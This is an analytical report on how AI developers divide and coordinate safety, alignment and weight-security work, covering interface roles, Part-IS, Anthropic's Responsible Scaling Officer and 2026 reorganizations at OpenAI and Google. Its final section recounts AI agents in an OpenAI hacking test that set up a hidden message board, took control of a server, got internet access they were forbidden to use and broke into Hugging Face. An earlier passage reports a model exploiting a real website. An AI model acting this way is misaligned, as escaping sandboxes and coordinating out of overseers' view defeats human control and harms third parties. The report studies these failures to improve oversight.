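The list of assumptions is the most useful part of the review. All three teams write that the evaluator's environment has no internet connection, but none of them can supply evidence. The weight-security team agrees to inspect it, and because the test is still two weeks away, the inspection doesn't use up any of the evaluator's time. The assumption could be wrong. OpenAI has reported that a misconfigured outside test environment let a model reach the internet, where it exploited a real website that it apparently mistook for part of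 the exercise.

The misuse team then objects that the evaluator hasn't given permission for anyone to monitor its traffic. The weight-security team won't open the accounts without some monitoring, and the alignment team worries that the evaluator will withdraw if pressed. The dispute goes to the executive, who proposes recording only when and from where each account connects. The evaluator accepts. The misuse team still thinks this is too little, and its objection is included in the record.

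The developer could have avoided part of the problem by running the test on its own premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols for outside assessors.

On the ninth day of the test, one of the evaluator's engineers installs a server with its own internet connection, from which the model can download software. Nobody at the developer has proposed a change, so no review takes place. If the record lists "any change to the network" as a reason to reopen the review, and the evaluator has agreed to report such changes, the engineer may call the developer and stop the affected tasks until someone has checked the server. But the engineer may consider it a software installation rather than a network change. Then the developer will find out only if someone talks to the evaluator every day and knows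 enough about all three teams' work to ask what the new server connects to.

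## What can a designated interface role do?

A company can create an interface role to make one person responsible for daily conversation between its safety and security teams. People with the same title, such as "safety lead", can have different levels of authority, from only forwarding messages to shutting down a test.

### Liaison, coordinator and accountable officer

The role can have one of three levels of authority. A liaison passes information between teams. A coordinator can also call meetings and demand answers. An accountable officer can stop work and is accountable for letting it continue. No standard specifies what each one needs, so the table gives estimates for a developer with three specialist teams.

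| | Liaison | Coordinator | Accountable officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None over other people's work | Can set a deadline for an answer and take a missing one to an executive | Can refuse approval or halt work until a named superior overrules the decision |
| Access | Each team's plans, meetings and incident messages | Also the evidence behind the plans, such as test results and access logs | Also the chief executive, the board and the engineers who can switch a system off |
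| Time | A few hours a week, more during a joint project | Most of the working week | A full post, with deputies if the power covers emergencies |
| Skill | Enough of each specialism to recognise what another team needs to hear | Also the ability to run a dispute and notice an evasive answer | Also judgement about how much remaining risk is acceptable |

Skill matters most for the liaison, who has no authority and must rely on the specialized knowledge that Lawrence and Lorsch found in successful liaisons.

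Many software companies have security champions, developers who stay on a product team and spend part of the week as its link to the security team. They pass on new rules, spot obvious weaknesses in designs and warn the security staff about planned changes. The arrangement is cheap, and champions hear about changes early from their teammates. But the product manager still sets their priorities, so the security work is likely to shrink when a deadline approaches. An AI developer could appoint champions too, such as an alignment researcher who keeps the security engineers informed about new sandbox tasks.

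The safety manager and cybersecurity manager on a vehicle project have more authority than a champion, but each runs one discipline, so neither holds an interface role.

### One responsible person in European aviation

European aviation law lets a company hand its information-security duties to a person who serves several organizations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023), known in the industry as Part-IS, covers most airlines, maintenance companies, training organizations and air traffic service providers. It deals with information-security risks that could affect flight safety, so these organizations have to consider security and safety together. The regulation has applied since 22 February 2026, or since 1 January 2026 for the provider of EGNOS, a European system that improves satellite navigation.

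Each of these companies has an accountable manager, an executive with the authority to finance whatever the aviation rules require. Under Part-IS, the accountable manager provides the resources for information security and sets the policy, but needs only a basic understanding of the regulation. The manager therefore appoints a person or group to make sure the company complies, and defines the limits of their authority. These people report directly to the accountable manager. They must have suitable knowledge and experience, and the company's procedures must determine who stands in during a long absence.

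A company has another option if it shares its security organization and procedures with other companies, or with parts of its own business that the aviation approval doesn't cover. For example, an airline group might run one security department for three airlines and a holiday-booking site. The accountable manager of each airline "may delegate its activities to a common responsible person". The manager and the delegate must then establish measures to fit the shared department's work into the running of each airline. Part-IS doesn't specify these measures, but a monthly meeting and a list of decisions that need both signatures would be an obvious start.

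The regulation requires that whoever holds the delegated duties have corporate authority to establish and maintain the structures, policies and procedures that the security system needs. The company must also record the common responsible person's name, duties and authority in a manual, along with an organization chart that shows the chains of accountability, so an inspector who finds a gap can look up who was responsible for closing it.

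EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, lets companies decide whether they need a separate representative for information security, based on the competencies the role requires. A small operator could presumably give the work to someone who already has safety duties, if that person knows enough about both fields.

The common responsible person mainly serves to put several organizations under one head of security, rather than to connect safety and security. The link to safety depends on coordination measures with an accountable manager who also runs an airline. AI developers can still borrow the combination of written duties, the authority to carry them out, and a required link to the executive who funds the work. It is hard to judge whether this arrangement works in aviation, because the rule has applied for less than a year.

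Part-IS also makes disputes easier to settle because it gives safety and security a common scale, as the car makers' injury ratings do. It requires aviation authorities to rate their own information-security risks by how likely a threat scenario is and how severe its consequences for safety would be. A coordinator at an AI developer would have no such scale.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

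The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, lists the appointment among the procedural commitments that carried over into later versions. A revision in October 2024 expanded the officer's duties.

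Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the officer is a member of staff responsible for putting the policy into practice. Six duties come with the post:

- proposing changes to the policy when needed
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
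- overseeing implementation, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and addressing reports of possible breaches
- deciding how the policy applies in unclear cases

The officer's largest regular task concerns the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report.

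The policy does not name a manager for the officer. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision together and must share it with the board and the trust. Employees can report a possible breach to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and complaints about the officer's conduct must reach a board member. These rules suggest that the post is senior, but they don't establish who can dismiss the officer, which would be the best test of the officer's independence.

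The officer's remit covers the work of all three specialist teams. A Risk Report must describe Anthropic's measures in security, deployment safeguards and alignment, and discuss how well they work. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misalignment lists weight security and sandboxing among the barriers to harm. To read that chapter properly, the officer has to ask the security engineers whether an argument by the alignment researchers holds. However, the remit covers only catastrophic risks, so an ordinary case of fraud would normally fall outside it.

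The Responsible Scaling Officer is therefore an accountable officer, with much more power than an interface role needs. But the post does not fully cover an interface role, because none of its six listed duties is to pass information between teams day to day. When Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in 2024, Anthropic was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work across teams. Dividing the job this way makes sense because a coordinator has time to find problems and an officer has the power to act on them.

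### How much the officer can stop

An officer whose approval is required can block work by refusing, because the work can't properly start without it. But Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what happens when the chief executive wants to proceed and the officer refuses. Since the decision belongs to both, either can presumably withhold approval. A chief executive who could replace the officer would still have more power over the decision.

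The officer also has fewer fixed rules to rely on now. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic now explains in its Risk Reports why a model's benefits justify its risks. It still commits to delays in some circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In other circumstances, an officer who could once have pointed to a missing safeguard now has to persuade the company that the model's risks outweigh its benefits.

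On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause on that scale probably needs the chief executive's support, whoever proposes it. Suspending one outside evaluator's accounts for an afternoon shouldn't need it, and a developer can delegate that power to someone who is on duty when the problem appears.

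### Power, information and loyalty

A coordinator who is responsible for preventing gaps between teams but can't make anyone close them will mostly get blamed for them. The aviation industry addresses this by putting the coordinator's authority in writing along with the duty. A developer can check whether it has done the same by asking what happens when a team ignores the coordinator's question for two days. If the coordinator can only ask again, the role is that of a liaison, whatever its title.

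Giving an interface role more authority doesn't give it more information. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging in Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests for the contractors who rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Anthropic later had a model scan the transcripts and staff read a selection of those it flagged, and they found no clearly concerning misuse.

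Anthropic's policy provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer throughout the eleven months. But an officer can only reject arrangements that are submitted for approval, and the February 2026 Risk Report did not address the contractor platforms as a source of risk. A liaison who regularly asked the people running each platform which protections were off would have had a better chance of finding the problem, but only if someone had thought to check those platforms.

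Employees are also more likely to share a doubt if they don't have to accuse anyone. In February, Anthropic (2026) added a way to ask informally whether something might breach the policy to its reporting rules. A coordinator at any developer could use such questions as early signs that two teams have different ideas about who is responsible.

Relying on one person creates a weak point. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, but a model can run tests at any hour. The aviation rule on deputies covers only long absences, so an AI developer that gives someone emergency powers would also need a rota for nights and weekends, and a log that lets the next person on duty continue unfinished work. Anthropic's policy does not provide for a deputy.

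A less obvious drawback is that specialists may stop talking to each other directly once a liaison exists, and any misunderstanding by the liaison then reaches every team. A good liaison reduces this danger by introducing the two people who need to talk and staying for their first conversation. The number of direct links will then grow again, but only where the work requires them.

Access to information can become a problem for a liaison as a company grows. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, where it previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. The company says some information important to the assessment is too sensitive to circulate widely. Restricting it is good security practice, but a liaison outside that group might pass messages between teams without knowing why they are urgent. Developers should clear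 interface staff to see whatever the teams they connect can see.

Divided loyalty is the hardest of these problems to remove. An alignment researcher who serves as a liaison for six months will return to a manager in the alignment team, and may hesitate to report that the team's tests are late. An officer's conflict of interest can be larger. A chief science officer who approves models judges risks produced by research they help lead. Anthropic bars outside reviewers, and everyone above them in their own organization, from having a financial interest in the company, but it sets no such condition for the officer.

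A developer can let an executive who has no launch date to meet set the interface employee's pay, after consulting all the connected teams. This helps when the employee is a liaison or coordinator, but for a senior officer, an outside check is more convincing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, so it could question the company's judgement as well as its wording.

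### The ninth day of the four-week test

In the invented test, the evaluator's engineer connects a new server to the internet on the ninth day and thinks of this as installing software. Suppose the developer has a liaison who calls the evaluator at nine every morning. The engineer mentions the server, and the liaison knows enough about sandboxes to ask what it connects to. All three of the developer's teams hear the answer by half past nine.

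The alignment team wants to stop the tasks in which the model installs software. The weight-security team replies that the weights are not at risk, and the misuse team waits for the other two to agree. The executive who could decide is on a flight until six in the evening. The liaison has done the job well but cannot make the decision, so the model can still reach the internet for eight and a half hours.

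A coordinator would get further. At half past nine, the coordinator asks each team to work out by eleven what the model could reach through the server and what should happen next. The weight-security engineers test the connection and find that it gives access to the whole internet. The teams now agree that the tasks should stop, so the coordinator asks the evaluator to stop them. The evaluator probably will, but the coordinator has no authority to require it.

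An accountable officer could stop the tasks at half past nine and investigate afterwards. The model runs on the developer's machines, so an engineer only has to suspend the evaluator's accounts. By noon, the evaluator has restricted the server to an approved list of software packages, the security engineers have tested the restriction, and the officer has restored the accounts. The evaluator has lost two and a half hours, less than 2 percent of a test lasting 20 eight-hour days.

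The same power could let a developer interrupt a test that was about to produce an embarrassing result. To limit this risk, the agreement with the evaluator could make each suspension lapse after 24 hours unless an executive confirms it, add the lost time to the end of the test, and allow the evaluator to publicly disclose the suspension. METR's review of Anthropic is a precedent for allowing disclosure. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

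The invented developer could appoint a temporary coordinator for its four-week test, which is too short to need a permanent officer. The coordinator would cover most of each working day and a deputy the remaining hours, both with the power to suspend accounts. The coordinator should start before the developer removes the filters, because the job includes asking each team for evidence that the evaluator's environment is closed.

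When evaluators stay at a developer, the person who handles their questions needs a lasting post and a trained deputy, because those questions will keep crossing team boundaries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have employee-like access. Evaluators with that much access may notice that two teams are each relying on the other for the same check. They should report it, but the developer shouldn't use them as regular go-betweens, because they would then be assessing coordination they had helped provide.

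## How do frontier AI developers divide the work today?

A coordinator needs to know which manager can settle a dispute between two teams, and at an AI developer that manager can change several times in a year. Outsiders learn about reporting lines mainly from internal memos that reach journalists, and they know the most about OpenAI and Google. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under the executive who already ran alignment, while its security staff apparently stayed under someone else. In August, journalists reported that Google was moving about 90 people who assess AI risks from Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its models, to the division that handles lobbying. Neither company clearly has three teams with three separate managers.

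One way to compare such arrangements is to find the lowest-ranking manager above both teams. If that person runs a department, the teams can get a decision the same day. If it is the chief executive of a large company, the teams will settle most disagreements between themselves or leave them unsettled.

### OpenAI before July 2026

After Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, left in July 2023, the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of new models.

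OpenAI's Preparedness team worked under a framework that covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. One team therefore assessed both what malicious users might do with a model and what the model might do by itself.

Some of the other teams were short-lived. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20 percent of its computing power but dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. It dissolved the AGI Readiness team that October, when its leader resigned, and the Mission Alignment team in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the last of these as a group of seven whose job was to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research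 again* calls it Superalignment's successor, which seems doubtful because promoting the mission is quite different from studying and correcting how models behave.

Less is known about security. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reports that Stuckey became the company's chief information security officer in 2024. But Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026) gives the same title to Knight, OpenAI's first security employee, who resigned on 26 January 2026. Stuckey may have run security alone since then, but neither article confirms this.

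Until early 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, oversaw the safety and security teams directly. By early April he had handed them over in order to raise money and build data centres. Safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. This evidence is second-hand, because the site was relaying a report by The Information, but Chen's part in the July reorganization is consistent with it.

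Altman was the nearest shared manager of safety and security both before and after this change. The heads of the two groups could previously take a dispute straight to him, but after the change it had to go through Chen and Brockman first. Altman had also just decided to spend less time on such questions.

### July 2026: safety under a research vice president

In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Zeff, who reported the departure for Wired, had seen a memo in which Chen said the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, then vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

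The change brought alignment and misuse work closer together. According to TNW, Heidecke's work included model alignment, rule-based reward systems, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so Safety Systems already did some of both. Safety Systems now shared a vice president with the rest of the alignment staff. Zeff doesn't list the teams that moved, and people who investigate individual abusive accounts may report to someone else.

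Chen's main reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, Chen added that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Thompson's rule supports this argument where a failed safety test leads to retraining, because the testers and trainers then have good reason to share a manager.

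Critics argued, in TNW's summary, that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product than one that reports separately. They cited no figures. Under the car makers' grades of independence, a tester in Jain's group could still review a model at grade I2 if the people who trained it have a different direct manager. The same tester would probably not meet the stricter grade I3, because Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety.

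If a tester finds in the middle of training that a model explains a dangerous laboratory technique too readily, Glaese can have the training changed that week, while a separate safety department could only request the change. But if the tester finds it three days before launch and asks for a month's delay, Glaese has to weigh that request against the research staff's work, and Chen and Altman may hear only what Glaese decides. Chen's argument is strongest during training and the critics' is strongest just before launch, so a company could give its safety staff a place in research during training and a separate route to the chief executive at release. OpenAI's advisory group and board committee offer something like that route, though leadership appoints the group's members.

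July's change was also smaller than the word "merger" suggests. If the account from the spring is right, the safety teams already reported to the chief research officer, so they were already in the research organization. Assuming that Glaese reports to Chen, the change moved them down a level within it and put one more manager between the head of safety systems and Altman.

### August 2026: the dispute over Preparedness

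In February OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness. He still held the post in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity.

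OpenAI denied the Financial Times's report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, which added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on 18 August. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

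The two accounts agree that the work continues and that different people are responsible for different subjects. They differ on whether three subject leads under a head of safety still make up a team. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to studying the consequences of self-improving AI. In *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, Dent (2026) reports the change as part of a restructuring.

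Whether somebody reads all the results together matters more than the label. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a model can sometimes escape from a weak sandbox, and the self-improvement lead finds that it can run experiments for days without supervision. Each finding alone might justify only modest precautions, but a model that could escape and then keep working calls for much stronger ones. A single preparedness team would have had a good chance of making that connection. Jain can also make it if the leads' reports arrive in time and Jain isn't busy with more urgent work.

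TNW also gives the case for splitting the team. A central risk office can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who sit with the engineers can get a problem fixed sooner. The evidence from August doesn't favour either side. OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capability on 7 August, so somebody was still running the tests a week or so after the reported break-up. But cyber capability is one subject with one lead, so the finding doesn't show whether OpenAI would notice a danger that spans several subjects.

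Other parts of the company were still being reorganized. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), published on 14 August, cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganization. It also reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August. So Glaese was in charge of alignment that summer, but it is unclear who ran it day to day.

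When safety and security leaders leave, informal arrangements between their teams are the first to be lost. Between January and July, OpenAI lost both a longtime head of security and its head of safety systems. If the two had informally agreed on, say, who checks the sandboxes, that agreement would have passed to their successors only if someone had written it down.

### Whether OpenAI's security staff moved too

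Neither change appears to have included the security organization. Zeff's and TNW's accounts of Chen's memo cover only safety teams, and the August reports concern the Preparedness team's work. That work includes "cybersecurity", which here means measuring whether a model could help someone attack a computer system. Protecting a model's weights is a different job, and having a cybersecurity lead under Jain doesn't mean Jain is in charge of it.

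Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to the Israeli news site CTech. Brockman might have meant that the security staff were moving. But security had reported to Brockman since the spring, so the simpler reading is that people under different executives would work together more closely.

The table puts the reported lines in order. It assumes that the account from the spring is accurate.

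| Time | Safety teams | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Before spring 2026 | Altman oversees them directly | Altman oversees it directly |
| Spring 2026 | Report to Chen | Reports to Brockman |
| July 2026 | Report to Glaese, in an organization under Chen | No change mentioned |
| August 2026 | Three subject leads report to Jain, who was placed under Glaese in July | No change mentioned |

Brockman's other duties raise a question about independence that has had less attention than the one about Glaese. In July, Brockman was leading OpenAI's product teams and also took on its go-to-market strategy, according to Zeff. If security still reported to Brockman, the staff protecting the model weights answered to the executive most directly responsible for selling access to the models. A security engineer who wanted to delay a product for two weeks to fix an access control would have needed approval from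 the same executive who wanted to launch it.

At a developer with these reporting lines, Glaese's counterpart could settle the first dispute in the hypothetical four-week test, where the alignment team wants longer tasks and the misuse team worries about the evaluator's passwords. But a disagreement between the misuse team and the weight-security team about monitoring the evaluator's traffic would have to go to the chief executive. On the misuse side that takes four steps, from a subject lead through the head of safety, the head of research and safety, and the head of research. On the security side it takes two, through the president, so the weight-security team would usually present its version first.

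### Google, 2024: responsible-AI teams move towards the models

Google has been splitting and merging teams that do similar work for at least as long. At the start of 2024, it divided a team of about 30 people that reviewed projects for ethical problems. About 90 percent of them moved to the company's trust and safety team, and the remaining three or so stayed where they were. The trust and safety team fights abuse of Google's services and belongs to the global affairs division, according to celebsover50's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a repost of a Wired story.

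In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a reorganization that concentrated the building of AI models in Google DeepMind. He told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would also join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to trust and safety, where it was investing more in testing. Pichai expected these moves to clarify who was accountable and to improve the exchange between the people working on models, on products and with users.

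In 2024, Google moved some of its reviewers closer to the models and others closer to the centre of the company. This division is reasonable if the two groups do different work. Researchers who want to change how a model learns need to be near its training, while analysts who look for fraud across Google's services benefit more from sitting together and comparing cases.

### Google, 2026: a risk team moves to global affairs

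The second move took a team out of DeepMind. In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, would join global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the change to early September. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically. Its work therefore covers both security, which includes the weapons risks, and safety, which includes most of the work on users' distress.

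It isn't clear how many of the 90 had come to DeepMind in 2024. The two moves went in opposite directions but may have involved different people.

Google said it made the move because many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and bringing the responsibility teams together would give them more influence over its models and products. It denied that the move would affect its safety work. In 2024 Google had wanted reviewers to be near the models, but in 2026 it wanted them to be near other reviewers. Both arrangements have advantages, and a team that moves to gain those of one usually loses some of those of the other.

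Staff told managers that the change would weaken their independence and limit what they could see of the Gemini developers' work, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). They feared that they might then not know which questions to study. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites the Journal's report.

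Google is moving its AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Sahara, 2026). Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the team, said it would keep its remit, headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and that Google would continue to support publication of its research. These assurances address concerns about the team's access more fully than concerns about its independence.

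Leaving the laboratory that builds the models should make a reviewer more independent of it, and under the car makers' rules it would be a step towards grade I3. The objection about independence arises because the team moved to global affairs, where people may have a different reason to soften its findings. Suppose the team discovers that a Gemini model gives dangerous help with a nerve agent. In DeepMind, the pressure to soften that finding would come from people with a launch date. People in global affairs have no model to launch, but they may have assured a government the month before that Google's models are safe. The car makers' definition of independence covers management, resources and authority to release a product, but not an interest in how the product looks to officials. An AI developer that borrows the grades should add that interest to the definition.

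The objection about access is the more serious of the two if King's assurances weaken over time. Like NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident, these testers could end up knowing much less than the people they review. A simple measure of access would be how long the team waits for a new version of a model. If it received one within a day while in DeepMind and waits two weeks a year later, it has lost access despite King's assurances.

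Disputes between the team and the developers also have to go further up to reach a shared manager. In August, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run DeepMind and report to Pichai, while Hassabis would give up day-to-day management and become its chair. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. DeepMind's staff and anyone outside the laboratory therefore have no shared manager below Pichai. Before the move, the head of DeepMind could have settled a disagreement between the risk testers and the Gemini developers.

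The alignment researchers who remain in DeepMind have the opposite problem, because they are close to the models but the executive above them is also responsible for releasing those models. Neither of the two messages to staff mentions safety or security teams, so they don't establish who leads alignment or where weight security belongs in the organization. Stanford's undated profile *Tom Lue* lists Lue as vice president of frontier AI global affairs at Google DeepMind, in charge of legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. At least some safety staff inside the laboratory therefore also worked under a policy executive.

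Google connects these groups through reviews. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes expert reviews before each AI launch, which check whether the product's safeguards are enough. Now that testers and developers are in different divisions, Google relies more on those reviews and on the safety cases that its framework requires for its most capable models.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

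Anthropic's published rules explain more about how it makes decisions than about how it organizes departments. The Responsible Scaling Officer's role links the three kinds of work, but it doesn't show whether the specialists report separately. Alignment-training and reinforcement-learning staff also work together on practice tasks, which they could do from one department or two.

Microsoft's clearest case of joint work is its AI red team, which combines safety and security only for testing. Microsoft's account of the team dates from January 2025 and is more about products that use AI models than about training the models, so it is weaker evidence about alignment and weight security.

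### The companies by model

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each combine two of the models, while Microsoft's only entry in the table is a merged team. An empty cell means only that the evidence above doesn't include such an arrangement.

| Developer | Merged | Shared review | Interface role | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and alignment staff under one research vice president; security apparently separate | Advisory group before a release; joint alerts to the safety, security and research teams | | Spring to August 2026 |
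| Google | Tests for weapons risks and studies of users in one team, outside the laboratory | Expert launch reviews and safety cases | | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | | Internal criticism of each Risk Report before approval | Responsible Scaling Officer, with power to approve | July 2026 |
| Microsoft | Red team for safety and security | | | January 2025 |

Glaese's organization at OpenAI is listed under "merged," but it is closer to a department with several teams, like the Energy Department's assessments office, than to one team whose manager can reassign people from one day to the next. A specialist there may feel the loss of independence that comes with a merger without getting to work side by side with a colleague from the other discipline.

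The charts also show which hand-offs are between the groups furthest apart in the reporting structure. At OpenAI, these are the alignment researchers and security engineers who work on the sandbox. By Thompson's reasoning, they belong together more than any others in the three teams, yet according to the reported management lines, nobody below Altman is in charge of both. They may still talk every day, and some sandbox engineers may already work in research. At Google, the groups furthest apart are the people who build Gemini and the people who test it for weapons risks. If the tests come once per release, a schedule can coordinate their work, but if a failed test means retraining the model, the two groups will need to work together every few days until the launch.

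## What did the events of 2026 show about gaps between teams?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the systems of outside organizations, chiefly Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks. Only the third led to a pause in the tests, which resumed about two days later.

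### Who knew what, and when

The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant most of them to work separately, but some left messages for each other on an internal server. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The last column gives the number of days until 20 July, when the company connected its tests with a break-in at Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people learned or decided | Days until 20 July |
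|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 55 |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down | 15 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 13 |
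| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | 4 |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | 3 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to start stopping the tests | 1 |

More than half of the 55 days passed between the sighting in May and the alert on 27 June.

OpenAI doesn't name the team that saw the behaviour in May, so it is unclear whether a safety team failed to warn a security team. The responders on 27 June started from a cybersecurity alert and found the message board themselves. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about it. The responders and those leaders probably all worked in security, and if so, the information was lost within one function. Merging safety with security would not have fixed that, but a log of recent incidents that every responder reads first might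 have.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a summary published the same day that they should have. The Next Web went further with its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, but an earlier response might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI responded on 5 July, and agents had internet access again early on 8 July.

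The account of who knew what comes only from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why, drawing on a total of six days of work at OpenAI. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

### Three chances to act earlier

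A shared review would probably have missed the odd behaviour in late May, because it starts from a proposal. A liaison who regularly asked each team what had surprised it would have had a better chance of noticing. The liaison would also have needed to explain to security engineers that the messages mattered because, once agents can share what they find, a weakness that one of them discovers is available to all. A merged team could have made the same connection, but only if it included the people who saw the messages. If those people were researchers running a training experiment, a merger of the safety and security teams would have left them out.

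On 27 June, responders knew about the message board and knew that agents were using the server to move around the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. One plausible reason is that the test asked models to attack software, so an alert about suspicious activity was to be expected. An alignment researcher might have asked whether the agents were still working on the task they had been given. An accountable officer could have stopped the test, but would have had to overrule the people who had just investigated it. The call seems to have needed someone from a second discipline, regardless of who managed whom.

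The restart on 7 July is the best argument for a shared review, because it was a distinct decision that did not have to be rushed. Security staff had removed a shared password, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the server. Those steps addressed how the agents had got in, but not why they kept looking for ways around their limits, which was a question for alignment researchers.

OpenAI's test results contained part of the answer. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. At a review before the restart, an alignment researcher could have proposed removing the unsolved tasks until someone had checked them. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a review without the right people would also have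 missed it.

Another delay arose between companies. When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. This time Hugging Face said its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Whoever made the first contact presumably had no reason to think about model tests, but someone who knew about both the break-in and the trouble on 5 July might have asked a different question.

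### What OpenAI changed

In part IX.D of the technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its categories of safety and security incidents. It plans to centralize incident response by adding a procedure for misaligned models to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure will set severity levels, name the teams that must respond, and specify who can stop an activity or approve restarting it. OpenAI has also introduced the joint alerts described earlier. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and have them rule out a real problem or pause the activity within another 30.

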